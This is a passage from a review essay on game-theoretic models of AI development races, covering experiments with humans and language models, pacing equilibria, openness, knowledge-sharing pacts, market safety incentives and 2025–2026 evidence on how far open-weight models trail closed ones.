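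The risk was also private, because a setback harmed only the person who suffered it. Stafford and colleagues find the same general pattern when risk is private, so the experiment is still relevant to the laggard's reason to gamble. It cannot show whether people would hold back to protect others, or whether a leader would hurry to prevent a laggard's disaster.

### Language models in the same game

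Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds of two-company races, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

A language model whose average was close to the human average could still play quite differently. The rival's previous action was the most informative predictor of human choices, with 48% of the total weight in a statistical model. For GPT-5-nano, the most informative predictor was the gap in progress, with 44%, and the rival's previous action had only 4%. Pham and colleagues treat such patterns only as descriptions of the models' output, because a model can give a valid answer without understanding the game. Their main comprehension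 test covered only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

Two of the models were also tested in races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate of unsafe choices rose steadily with the number of companies.

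These figures are hard to interpret because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies still shared a benefit of 4 per round, and each safe company still paid a cost of 1. If everyone was safe, each company earned a third of a unit per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five. Pham and colleagues therefore do not claim to have isolated the effect of competition.

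Races with more than two companies allowed them to compare leaders, companies in the middle and companies in last place. In some races they also told the model how willing its company's executive was to take risks. The table shows how often each model chose UNSAFE. Companies tied for first are counted as leaders.

| Model and instruction | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no instruction | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
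| GPT-5-nano, low appetite for risk | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium appetite | 40.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, high appetite | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no instruction | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

Without an instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. When instructed to have a medium or high appetite for risk, it took more risks when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal may only reflect who becomes the leader, since a company that often plays UNSAFE moves faster and is more likely to be in front. The same problem affects the human experiment, where winners played UNSAFE 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experiment would have to assign positions at random to separate the effect of position from that of past choices.

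### Whose safety, and can the laggard still win?

The claim that close rivals are dangerous and the claim that laggards are dangerous are often compatible, because they often describe different developers. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example with moderate decisiveness and high enmity, a developer that is far behind is less careful than one that is level with its rival, but the race is much safer when the gap is wide, because the careful leader usually wins. Stronger evidence that people take more risks when they are behind would still not show that a wider gap makes the whole race more dangerous.

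Stafford and colleagues disagree with the closeness result about the race as a whole, for two reasons. First, catching up in their model lets the laggard deploy the same basic version of the technology with a much lower risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, higher capability helps a developer win but does not make a system with a given safety level any less dangerous. Second, the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can win from behind. Its chance of success when it gets to act does not depend on how far ahead the leader is, so a lead alone does not protect the leader from the laggard's gamble.

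*Safety Not Guaranteed* accordingly limits the claim to highly adversarial rivals and a laggard fairly close to the leader's capability. A laggard too far behind to succeed gives up, much like the discouraged followers in patent races, and the risk is then often at its lowest. As winning comes within reach, the laggard starts taking risks. If it draws level, it may become careful again, unless enmity is so high that evenly matched rivals also rush. The most dangerous gap can therefore be a moderate one. If a losing developer can also cause a disaster, as in one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' extensions, the laggard's carelessness matters even when it has little chance of winning.

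This makes policies that change the gap hard to judge. Stafford and colleagues note that either helping a reckless laggard catch up or helping the leader pull further ahead could reduce the risk. Greater openness could let a capable laggard catch up and make it more careful, but it could also bring a previously hopeless one close enough to gamble. They suggest that reducing enmity may be more effective. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk of disaster, whatever the gap.

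## The case that shared danger makes rivals hold back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support pausing AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with this exchange. A developer in this position wants to slow down only if its rivals do too.

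In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published two months later, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. Unlike the developers in most race models, these firms can change speed at any moment, and each sees what the other has done.

### Racing and pacing

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the higher of the two capabilities is the frontier. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, both firms face a hazard that can grow as the gap widens.

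Until a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, each firm earns:

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Racing at full speed makes a firm's own profit grow at rate α, and a racing rival makes it shrink at rate β. Here α is larger than β, so if both firms race, both profits grow at rate α − β.

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy depends on a firm's position:

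- A follower races until it catches up.
- A leader may race to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the threshold reaches it first, it moves forward with the threshold at speed *g*.
- Two level firms race while they are below the threshold, and move forward with it at speed *g* once they reach it. If they are a little above it, they both pause. If they are far above it, they race.

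A pacing leader gives up its lead, and in return it gets a rival that stops racing once the two are level.

### When holding back pays

Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold, and they discount future profits at rate *r*. If both pace forever, they face no danger and their profits grow at rate *g*(α − β). If both race forever, profits grow faster, but a disaster may end them. As a multiple of current yearly profit, each firm's future is worth:

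both pace: 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]

both race: 1/[*r* − (α − β) + *h*]

The effective hazard, *h*, is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the real, possibly rising, hazard. Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if:

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the firms avoid, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If α − β is 0.10 a year and *g* is 0.5, the effective hazard has to be at least 5% a year.

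This condition alone does not make pacing an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players also do better if both hold back, but each gains by defecting, so neither holds back. Pacing can be an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model because if one firm speeds up from a tie, its rival immediately does the same, leaving the first firm in a race with almost no lead. Each firm is therefore choosing between both pacing and both racing, and it prefers that both pace whenever the condition holds.

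Racing may still be an equilibrium too. If the rival will race regardless, a leader that slows down to speed *g* gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth and gets nothing back from its rival. It gains from slowing down only if *h* is larger than that. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- **Only racing:** *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β).
- **Both racing and pacing:** *h* is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, including the two end points.
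- **Only pacing:** *h* is above (1 − *g*)α.

The middle region, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, is (1 − *g*)β wide. This width equals what each firm gains from its rival's slowdown, so the region widens as rivals hurt each other more by advancing.

For example, if α is 0.30, β is 0.20, *g* is 0.5, *r* is 0.15 and the hazard is constant above the threshold, the cutoffs are 5% and 15% a year.

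| Effective hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 8% | 7.7 | 10 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4.0 | 10 | Pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle region where the leader's choice depends on what its rival will do after catching up. A firm with a small lead is at the safety threshold and considers slowing down to let its rival draw level. If the rival will then keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. If the rival will pace instead, slowing down is worth about 0.370 by the model's formulas, so the leader slows down.

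Greater danger, more patience and faster safety progress all favor pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the illustration, the cutoffs fall to 2% and 6%, so an 8% hazard removes the racing equilibrium. Better safety research makes developers speed up in Gan's model, but here it reduces what firms give up by pacing, because they can advance as fast as safety does. If the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance above the threshold, however, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close *g* comes to 1.

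Firms can also wait too long to pause. Capability already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so pausing carries more risk the longer safety takes to catch up. At the 8% hazard in the illustration, two evenly matched firms pause if safety would catch up within about 2.3 years and race if it would take longer.

### Why seeing a rival's progress helps

Because firms do not see everything their rivals build, Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which a new capability stays hidden for a fixed lag and affects profits and danger only once the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it starts too late to close the gap.

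In the illustration, at an effective hazard of 6%, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 1 year. The limit rises to about 3.1 years at 8% and about 5.8 years at 10%. Below the lower hazard cutoff no lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium in this version at every hazard, because a firm that slows down alone from a tie does not reduce the danger while its rival still sets the frontier. This equilibrium test is weaker than the one behind the three regions, since it requires only that no firm would gain by changing its original plan.

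Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, inside the companies. The best-known result from Armstrong and colleagues' model is the opposite, that seeing rivals' capabilities usually raises the risk.

The reversal occurs because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can observe and respond to each other. Shared danger cannot explain it, because a disaster harms every developer in both models. In the 2013 model, a developer that learns its rival is close can cut safety without the rival seeing and responding. When firms can keep adjusting, each can make its own restraint depend on the other's. Armstrong and colleagues' developers also learn how capable their rivals are before they choose, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn how their rivals behave during the race.

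In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a firm's decision to stop advancing the frontier for good. Danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, competition cannot push the frontier past a definite limit. At that limit, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well. If firms are slow to detect a stop, the firm that stops falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium. In their example, this happens when detecting a stop takes more than 15 units of time on average.

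Better observation does not always help when firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. Faster detection makes it cheaper to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, so a firm that would have stopped at an agreed date may prefer to wait. At their settings, suppose each firm gives its rival a 10% chance of being willing to stop. By their formulas, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria if detection takes 2 units of time on average. If it takes 1.25, firms race forever in every equilibrium. If it takes 0.8, endless mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore do harm where a large one would help. (The required level of trust is this low because the example assumes an extremely high hazard.)

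### When the danger drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about shared danger. Two players race to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first takes most of its value. Let *V* be that value, *q* the chance that the system is safe, *C* the cost of a disaster to each player, *I* the cost of deploying and *S* the share of the value that goes to the second player. If one player deploys, the payoffs are:

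leader: (1 − *S*)*qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *I*

follower: *SqV* − (1 − *q*)*C*

Both expect the same loss from disaster, (1 − *q*)*C*. A player that compares leading with following subtracts one payoff from the other, and this term cancels. It prefers to lead if:

*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*q*]

The size of the disaster does not appear. But deploying has a positive expected value for the leader only if:

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *q*)*C*]/[(1 − *S*)*q*]

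Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". For example, let *q* be 0.8, *C* 1,000, *I* 10 and *S* 0. The players rush to deploy once *V* passes 12.5, but deploying is worth the risk to the leader only when *V* is above 262.5. When *V* is 100, the leader expects −130 and the follower −200, so each would rather lead. If a disaster does ten times as much harm (*C* = 10,000), the leader expects −1,930 and the follower −2,000. Leading is still better by 70, and the suicide region is much wider.

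The danger can even speed up deployment. If a player believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, the disaster terms no longer cancel. Deploying first then seems to the player to prevent an expected loss of 100, on top of the other gains. The worse the player thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to hurry.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. One gives the second player a share of the prize, as the windfall clause would. In the example, that share would have to be about 49% to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players combined. The other makes the leader put up a bond, which it loses if it deploys without a safety certificate. To have the same effect, the bond would have to be twice the loss each player would suffer in the disaster, which Tan accepts is impossible when the disaster is global ruin.

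The calculation leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys at that same moment with the same chance of disaster, so the follower's payoff includes the full risk of disaster. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, the player would compare −130 with at least 0, and the size of the disaster would matter again. In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, waiting preserves the status quo, so the value needed to justify a first strike rises with the cost of war. With the same numbers, that value would be 262.5, which is also the value at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the leader.

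### What a developer expects its rival to do

A model from RAND, an American policy research organization, allows for both possibilities. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, each loses *c* because of the added danger. If both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is below one half.

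Accelerating against a rival that stays at the baseline brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) at a cost of *c*. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If the cost is larger, it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, so the expected gain is 24. The table shows each country's best choice and lists the payoff from accelerating before the payoff from baseline development.

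| Shared cost (*c*) | If the rival chooses baseline | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Accelerate (74 against 60) | Accelerate (50 against 26) |
| 40 | Baseline (44 against 60) | Accelerate (20 against −4) |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 however large the shared harm is, because the country suffers that harm either way. The harm therefore cancels out of the comparison, as in Tan's argument. If the rival chooses baseline, the country suffers the harm only if it accelerates, so a large enough harm makes baseline the better choice. The bottom row resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm's best choice also depends on what it expects the other to do.

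Tan answers that RAND's model describes the time before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way, the rival accelerates by default. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also already developing at speed, and they can still slow down together. The difference is whether a rival can still see and respond to restraint. Tan's assumption is most plausible just before deployment, when the rival may have no time to respond.

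In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the assumption, arguing that no country is certain to race and that a country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, making the fear self-fulfilling. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. Tan's result therefore matters most for a developer that has already reached that conclusion, rightly or wrongly.

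The cancellation also requires that a second accelerating country add nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this as an assumption that later work could change. If a second accelerating country raised the cost to each by more than 24 in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated. Similarly, in the pacing-only region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can lower the danger by slowing down alone, because it sets the frontier.

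Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Both can then hold back because each knows that if either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This threat can work even when a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. For the case in the top row of the table, suppose that in each round without AGI, a country earns 10 if both hold back, 5 if both accelerate, and 12 if it accelerates alone. By their formula, the threat keeps both countries holding back if AGI has less than about a 49% chance of arriving in each round. As AGI becomes more imminent, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a country for accelerating. The threat also fails if countries cannot detect acceleration, so Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

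Tan agrees that monitoring can reduce the pressure to rush early in a race, since a leader that can confirm its rival is far from deployment knows it has time for safety. But Tan expects monitoring to do harm near the end, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may have no better option than to rush out an unsafe system. The laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model gambles for a similar reason.

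### More than two developers

All of these models have two players. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that their limit on the frontier extends to any number of firms if every firm immediately sees when another stops. Each firm can then stop knowing that the others will see it and can stop in turn with the same assurance, until the last remaining firm also prefers to stop. Tan also expects the cancellation to hold with more players, because every player's payoff still includes the loss from a disaster. Neither paper works out a full model with many players and imperfect observation.

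With more players, a firm that stops would probably wait longer for all its rivals to notice, which they must do before the danger ends. If each rival takes a year on average to notice, independently of the others, the average wait until the last one notices is 1 year with one rival, 2.1 years with four and 2.8 years with nine. But more rivals might detect cheating sooner, because only one of them has to discover it and tell the rest. This advantage disappears if nobody outside the firm can see a new system before its release.

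Trust would also be harder to sustain with more rivals. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing to hold back, the chance that all are willing is 90% with one rival, 66% with four and 39% with nine. If all firms threaten to race after a single violation, adding firms also creates more chances for a violation, or a false report of one, to end restraint for everyone. Without such a threat, one developer's restraint may achieve little, as in Gan's three-developer model.

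Not every developer has to join a pause, however. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, only the frontier creates danger, so a firm far below the safety threshold can race without adding to the risk. But followers catch up while the leaders pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the more developers have to join it.

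## The case that openness removes the race or leaves safety unchanged

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness would tighten the race because laggards could use the leader's published research instead of doing it themselves. By openness he means releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights as promptly as is practical. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work near the frontier and the leader's margin shrinks.

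Bostrom imagines that making a finished system safe takes six more months. A developer with a small lead that spends those months on safety may be overtaken by a less careful one, and if enough competitors are near the frontier, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards. The leader would also risk being overtaken if it used a safety method that weakened its system, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. Openness may also speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety researchers would publish most of their work anyway.

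Bostrom favors some kinds of openness, including publishing safety methods and developers' goals. He also expects openness in general to make it harder for a small group to monopolize the benefits of AI. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, contains no formal model. Later models suggest that sharing knowledge need not lower safety and might end the race.

### One shared frontier

Gan considers the extreme case, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All *N* developers then work from one shared frontier and complete the takeoff period on the same date. How fast the frontier advances depends on *z*, the average share of computing power that developers put into capability research.

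Sharing removes the contest for the prize. A developer's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward equally, so its chance of winning stays at 1/*N*.

Sharing also changes how a developer weighs the danger. Suppose all the developers could bring arrival forward by a month if each did a little more research, which would add *V* to the cumulative hazard. If only one of them does so, the average rises by 1/*N* as much. Arrival comes forward by 1/*N* of a month, which is worth *r*/*N* to that developer, and the hazard rises by *V*/*N*. In equilibrium the two are equal:

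*V*/*N* = *r*/*N*, which is the same as *V* = *r*

In the racing condition, each developer also counted only *V*/*N* of the danger, but it gained a full month from its own research. Here it gains only 1/*N* of a month. Its benefit from speed has shrunk in the same proportion as its share of the danger, so it makes the choice that would be best for all the developers together, even though it is no more concerned about the others than before.

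Ideal openness gives the same result as a common rule because the condition is *V* = *r* in both cases. With three developers, the research share is 0.06% instead of 50%, and the probability of disaster is 6% instead of 75%. The condition determines only the average share, so each developer could contribute 0.06%, or one could contribute 0.18% and the others nothing.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, two developers with equal capabilities take no precautions, because a slight cut in safety is enough to win. In Gan's ideal case, by contrast, rivals immediately share whatever a developer gains by hurrying, so hurrying can't put anyone ahead, and a close race loses the feature that makes it dangerous.

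### How real releases differ

An open-weight release provides much less than this. It doesn't include the training data, the code or the lessons from failed experiments, and it reveals little about the developer's next model.

Developers also publish late, and Gan notes that a developer keeps a head start for the length of the lag, which brings back part of the contest. At Gan's racing speed, capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to reach the end, and those 3 months contain three quarters of the danger. With a three-month lag, a developer could therefore finish when its rivals had seen its findings only up to the halfway point. At Gan's settings, a three-month lead over two rivals that are level with each other raises a developer's chance of winning from 33% to 39%, and a six-month lead raises it to 44%. Bostrom points out that some lag is unavoidable,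 because copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator shares it freely.

A developer could also use everyone else's findings and keep its own private. With three developers, the first month of a private lead is worth about 2.5% of a developer's stake at Gan's settings. At the slow shared pace, a month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25%, so the gain from secrecy is ten times the added danger from moving a month faster. Gan therefore presents the result as a benchmark for complete and immediate publication, and does not claim that developers would publish this way without enforcement.

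The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever domestic developers publish while publishing nothing themselves. A government could try to restrict readership to domestic developers, but it would need some way to control foreign access.

Openness removes the race only if all developers also finish at the same time. If they share algorithms but have different amounts of computing power, as Bostrom expects, the developer with the most chips may finish first. The race would then continue as a competition for chips.

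Gan also assumes that every developer has the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that two of three developers put the risk of disaster from full-speed development at 75%, while the third puts it at 25%. By Gan's figures, the third would prefer an average research share of 0.72%. It can achieve this alone by putting about 2.2% of its own computing power into research, and the other two can respond only by stopping their own research. If the two worried developers are right, the risk is then about 17% by the model's formulas, instead of 6%. That is still far below the 75% from racing, but the least worried developer now determines how fast everyone advances. Bostrom's concern about the least careful competitor therefore applies even when the frontier is fully shared.

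### Knowledge in exchange for restraint

A leader can also share knowledge on condition that the laggard stays out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a pact between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft marked as preliminary. They name it after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and verifies that they are not using it to build weapons.

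In each period, each state decides whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause a failure that harms both states. Every discovery is useful in itself, and any discovery at the frontier may be transformative AI, which ends the race. The states split the benefit of knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps all the benefit of knowledge only it has. A failure is a limited loss and can happen many times, unlike the disaster in most race models.

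Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the laggard does any research, or the leader withholds a unit it owes, the pact ends permanently and both return to their non-cooperative strategies.

Both states can gain from this arrangement. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Failures also become rarer, because only one state does research and the knowledge it shares has already been tested.

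Whether the pact holds depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research has a 40% chance of making a discovery each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner receives a payoff of 1 per period and the loser receives −4.

| Gap, in units of knowledge | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
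|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the pact | Shares | Pact holds |
| 3 or more | Would accept the pact | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard one unit behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A laggard three or more units behind would accept the pact, but it poses too little threat for the leader to concede anything. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They establish it partly by numerical computation, and the effect requires high stakes and a moderate benefit from ordinary discoveries.

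This pattern depends on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops research even without a pact. If they are worth somewhat more but failures are damaging, the leader may share knowledge with a very distant laggard just to prevent it from causing failures. If discoveries are worth too much compared with the danger, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

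Reducing the loss from a rival's victory can also prevent the pact. When Stafford and Trager lower this loss from 4 to 1 in the example, the laggard would accept the pact whatever the gap, but the leader would never offer it. In most of the earlier models, by contrast, a smaller loss makes the race safer.

### Why unconditional release gives up the bargain

Stafford and Trager do not model publication to everyone, but their pact works only because the leader can withhold knowledge. If the leader publishes everything, the laggard receives it whether or not it does its own research, so the leader has nothing left to offer in return for holding back. Publishing everything would also close the gap, and in the example the laggard already prefers to race when it is one unit behind.

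A developer might instead release each old model as it finishes a new one. This keeps the gap roughly constant, as the pact's schedule does, but it doesn't make access conditional in the same way. If a laggard races, the developer can stop future releases, but it cannot recall parameters that others have already copied. Because a public release reaches every laggard, the developer also cannot cut off one that races without cutting off those that held back.

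Paying the laggard to stay out has the opposite problem. The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, and once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

The pact can sometimes survive poor monitoring. Stafford and Trager find that it can hold even if the laggard can do research in secret, especially when the breakthrough is far off or failures are likely to be harmful. They find that it can also hold when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. The leader then has to share on a fixed schedule, and the pact may collapse if the leader happens to have nothing new to share when a transfer is due.

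Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The original American and Soviet draft didn't offer this access. Countries that might have built a bomb within a decade insisted on access, which fits the idea that leaders share only with laggards that pose a threat.

It is harder to establish whether the shared technology slowed the spread of weapons. Stafford and Trager cite some studies that find countries receiving civilian assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers required recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. This made the exchange much more like the pact in the model, and political scientist Rebecca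 Gibbons finds that the prospect of assistance persuaded some countries to join the treaty.

### When customers pay for safety

A developer may also invest in safety because its customers want a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency would pay for a safer model or train the model further itself.

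The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over its fee. Each firm can add training of its own before the firms compete for customers. Let *n* be the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* the amount a firm adds. The provider's data suits the firm's tasks less well, so it counts as only *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. A firm's accident costs are proportional to:

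*b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *b* measures how much accidents cost the firm, and β how quickly training reduces them. The firm adds data until the next unit would save it no more than that unit costs. If *A* measures how strongly a firm's costs affect its profit and λ is the price of a unit of data, the total it aims for is:

*k* + *n*^ρ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

If the provider does more, the firm does correspondingly less. If the provider alone exceeds this total, the firm adds nothing.

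In the basic model, the provider pays none of the accident costs, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for a safer AI model. Suppose access is worth 100 to each of ten firms after running costs, and the provider has enough bargaining power to charge half of that, or 50 per firm. If more safety training would raise the value to each firm by 10, the provider's fees would rise by 5 per firm, or 50 in total. The provider would pay up to 50 for the training, although the training would add 100 in total value. It invests too little because the firms keep half the benefit.

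Now suppose a free open-weight model would be worth 60 to each firm. A firm bargains only over the remaining 40, so the fee falls from 50 to 20. But extra training that adds 10 to the value of the provider's model still raises the fee by 5, from 20 to 25. The provider earns less, but it gains as much from the extra training as before. This is why Tsoy finds that open-weight alternatives reduce fees without changing equilibrium investment in safety.

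Tsoy extends similar reasoning to several competing providers, but it holds only if customers find it hard to switch. Otherwise, the providers undercut one another until they earn nothing from their customers and leave the market. When more customer firms compete with one another, each wants less safety training because its profits are smaller, but the provider can spread the cost of its own training over more customers. Total safety training can therefore fall at first as firms are added and rise later.

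### What the result needs

Safety training continues only if the provider stays in business. In the example, an open-weight alternative reduces the provider's total fees from 500 to 200. If its costs are 300, it leaves the market. Those costs include running the system and safety training, but not building the language model, so Tsoy's model may understate how easily lower fees could drive a provider out.

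Firms that switch to the open-weight model may end up with less safety training. Suppose a firm aims for a total of 100 units, and a provider with many customers supplies the equivalent of 150. The firm adds nothing and keeps all 150. If it switches to an open-weight model with 1 unit of basic safety training, it adds 99 and stops at 100. Tsoy notes that total investment is generally lower in the open-weight case. If the provider had supplied only 60, the firm would have reached 100 either way, but after switching it would have to add 99 units itself instead of 40.

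The argument also assumes that the open-weight model stays the same when the provider invests. Suppose the provider publishes its safety methods and the open-weight model's developer adopts them, so that both models become worth 10 more to each firm. The values are then 110 and 70, but the difference is still 40, so the fee does not rise. The openness about safety that Bostrom recommends could therefore remove a commercial reason to do safety research, although more developers would benefit from any research done.

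Tsoy also assumes that access to AI does not let one firm drive its competitors out of business and that missing safety training does not cost a firm much relative to its profits. The model applies to ordinary errors that more training data can reduce and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

This exclusion limits how far the result applies to a race. A travel agency pays for a chatbot that gives reliable advice because it bears some of the losses from bad advice. It has little reason to pay for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, unless the law or its customers require it. Without that pressure, *b* is zero in the formula and no firm wants additional training. The provider does none, because it cannot charge for it. An open-weight competitor therefore also leaves investment in this kind of safety unchanged, at zero.

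## How well the assumptions fit AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about how close rivals are, what a small lead is worth, who can cause a disaster and what developers can see of one another. There is now some evidence on each of these, mostly about capability and very little about safety.

### How far behind the followers are

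In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. Edwards and Emberson measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time from that date to the day being measured.

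This is a lenient test. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When they instead required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The top open-weight model in their data, Kimi K2.6, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had therefore not caught up with it by the stricter test, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of either score.

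Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why even six months may understate how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public benchmarks. Leading closed developers also do not always release their best models, and Epoch can score only models that are publicly available.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking. AISI gave two open-weight models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

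AISI also ran longer tests in which a model has to attack a whole simulated network. One of them has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even at release. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and none has active defenders.

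AISI's and Epoch AI's estimates of the lag for open-weight models moved in opposite directions. AISI's earlier estimate was 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, for models released between January and September 2025, and its newer estimate is shorter. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was an average of 3 months for January 2023 to October 2025, and its newer estimate is slightly longer. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about 7 months.

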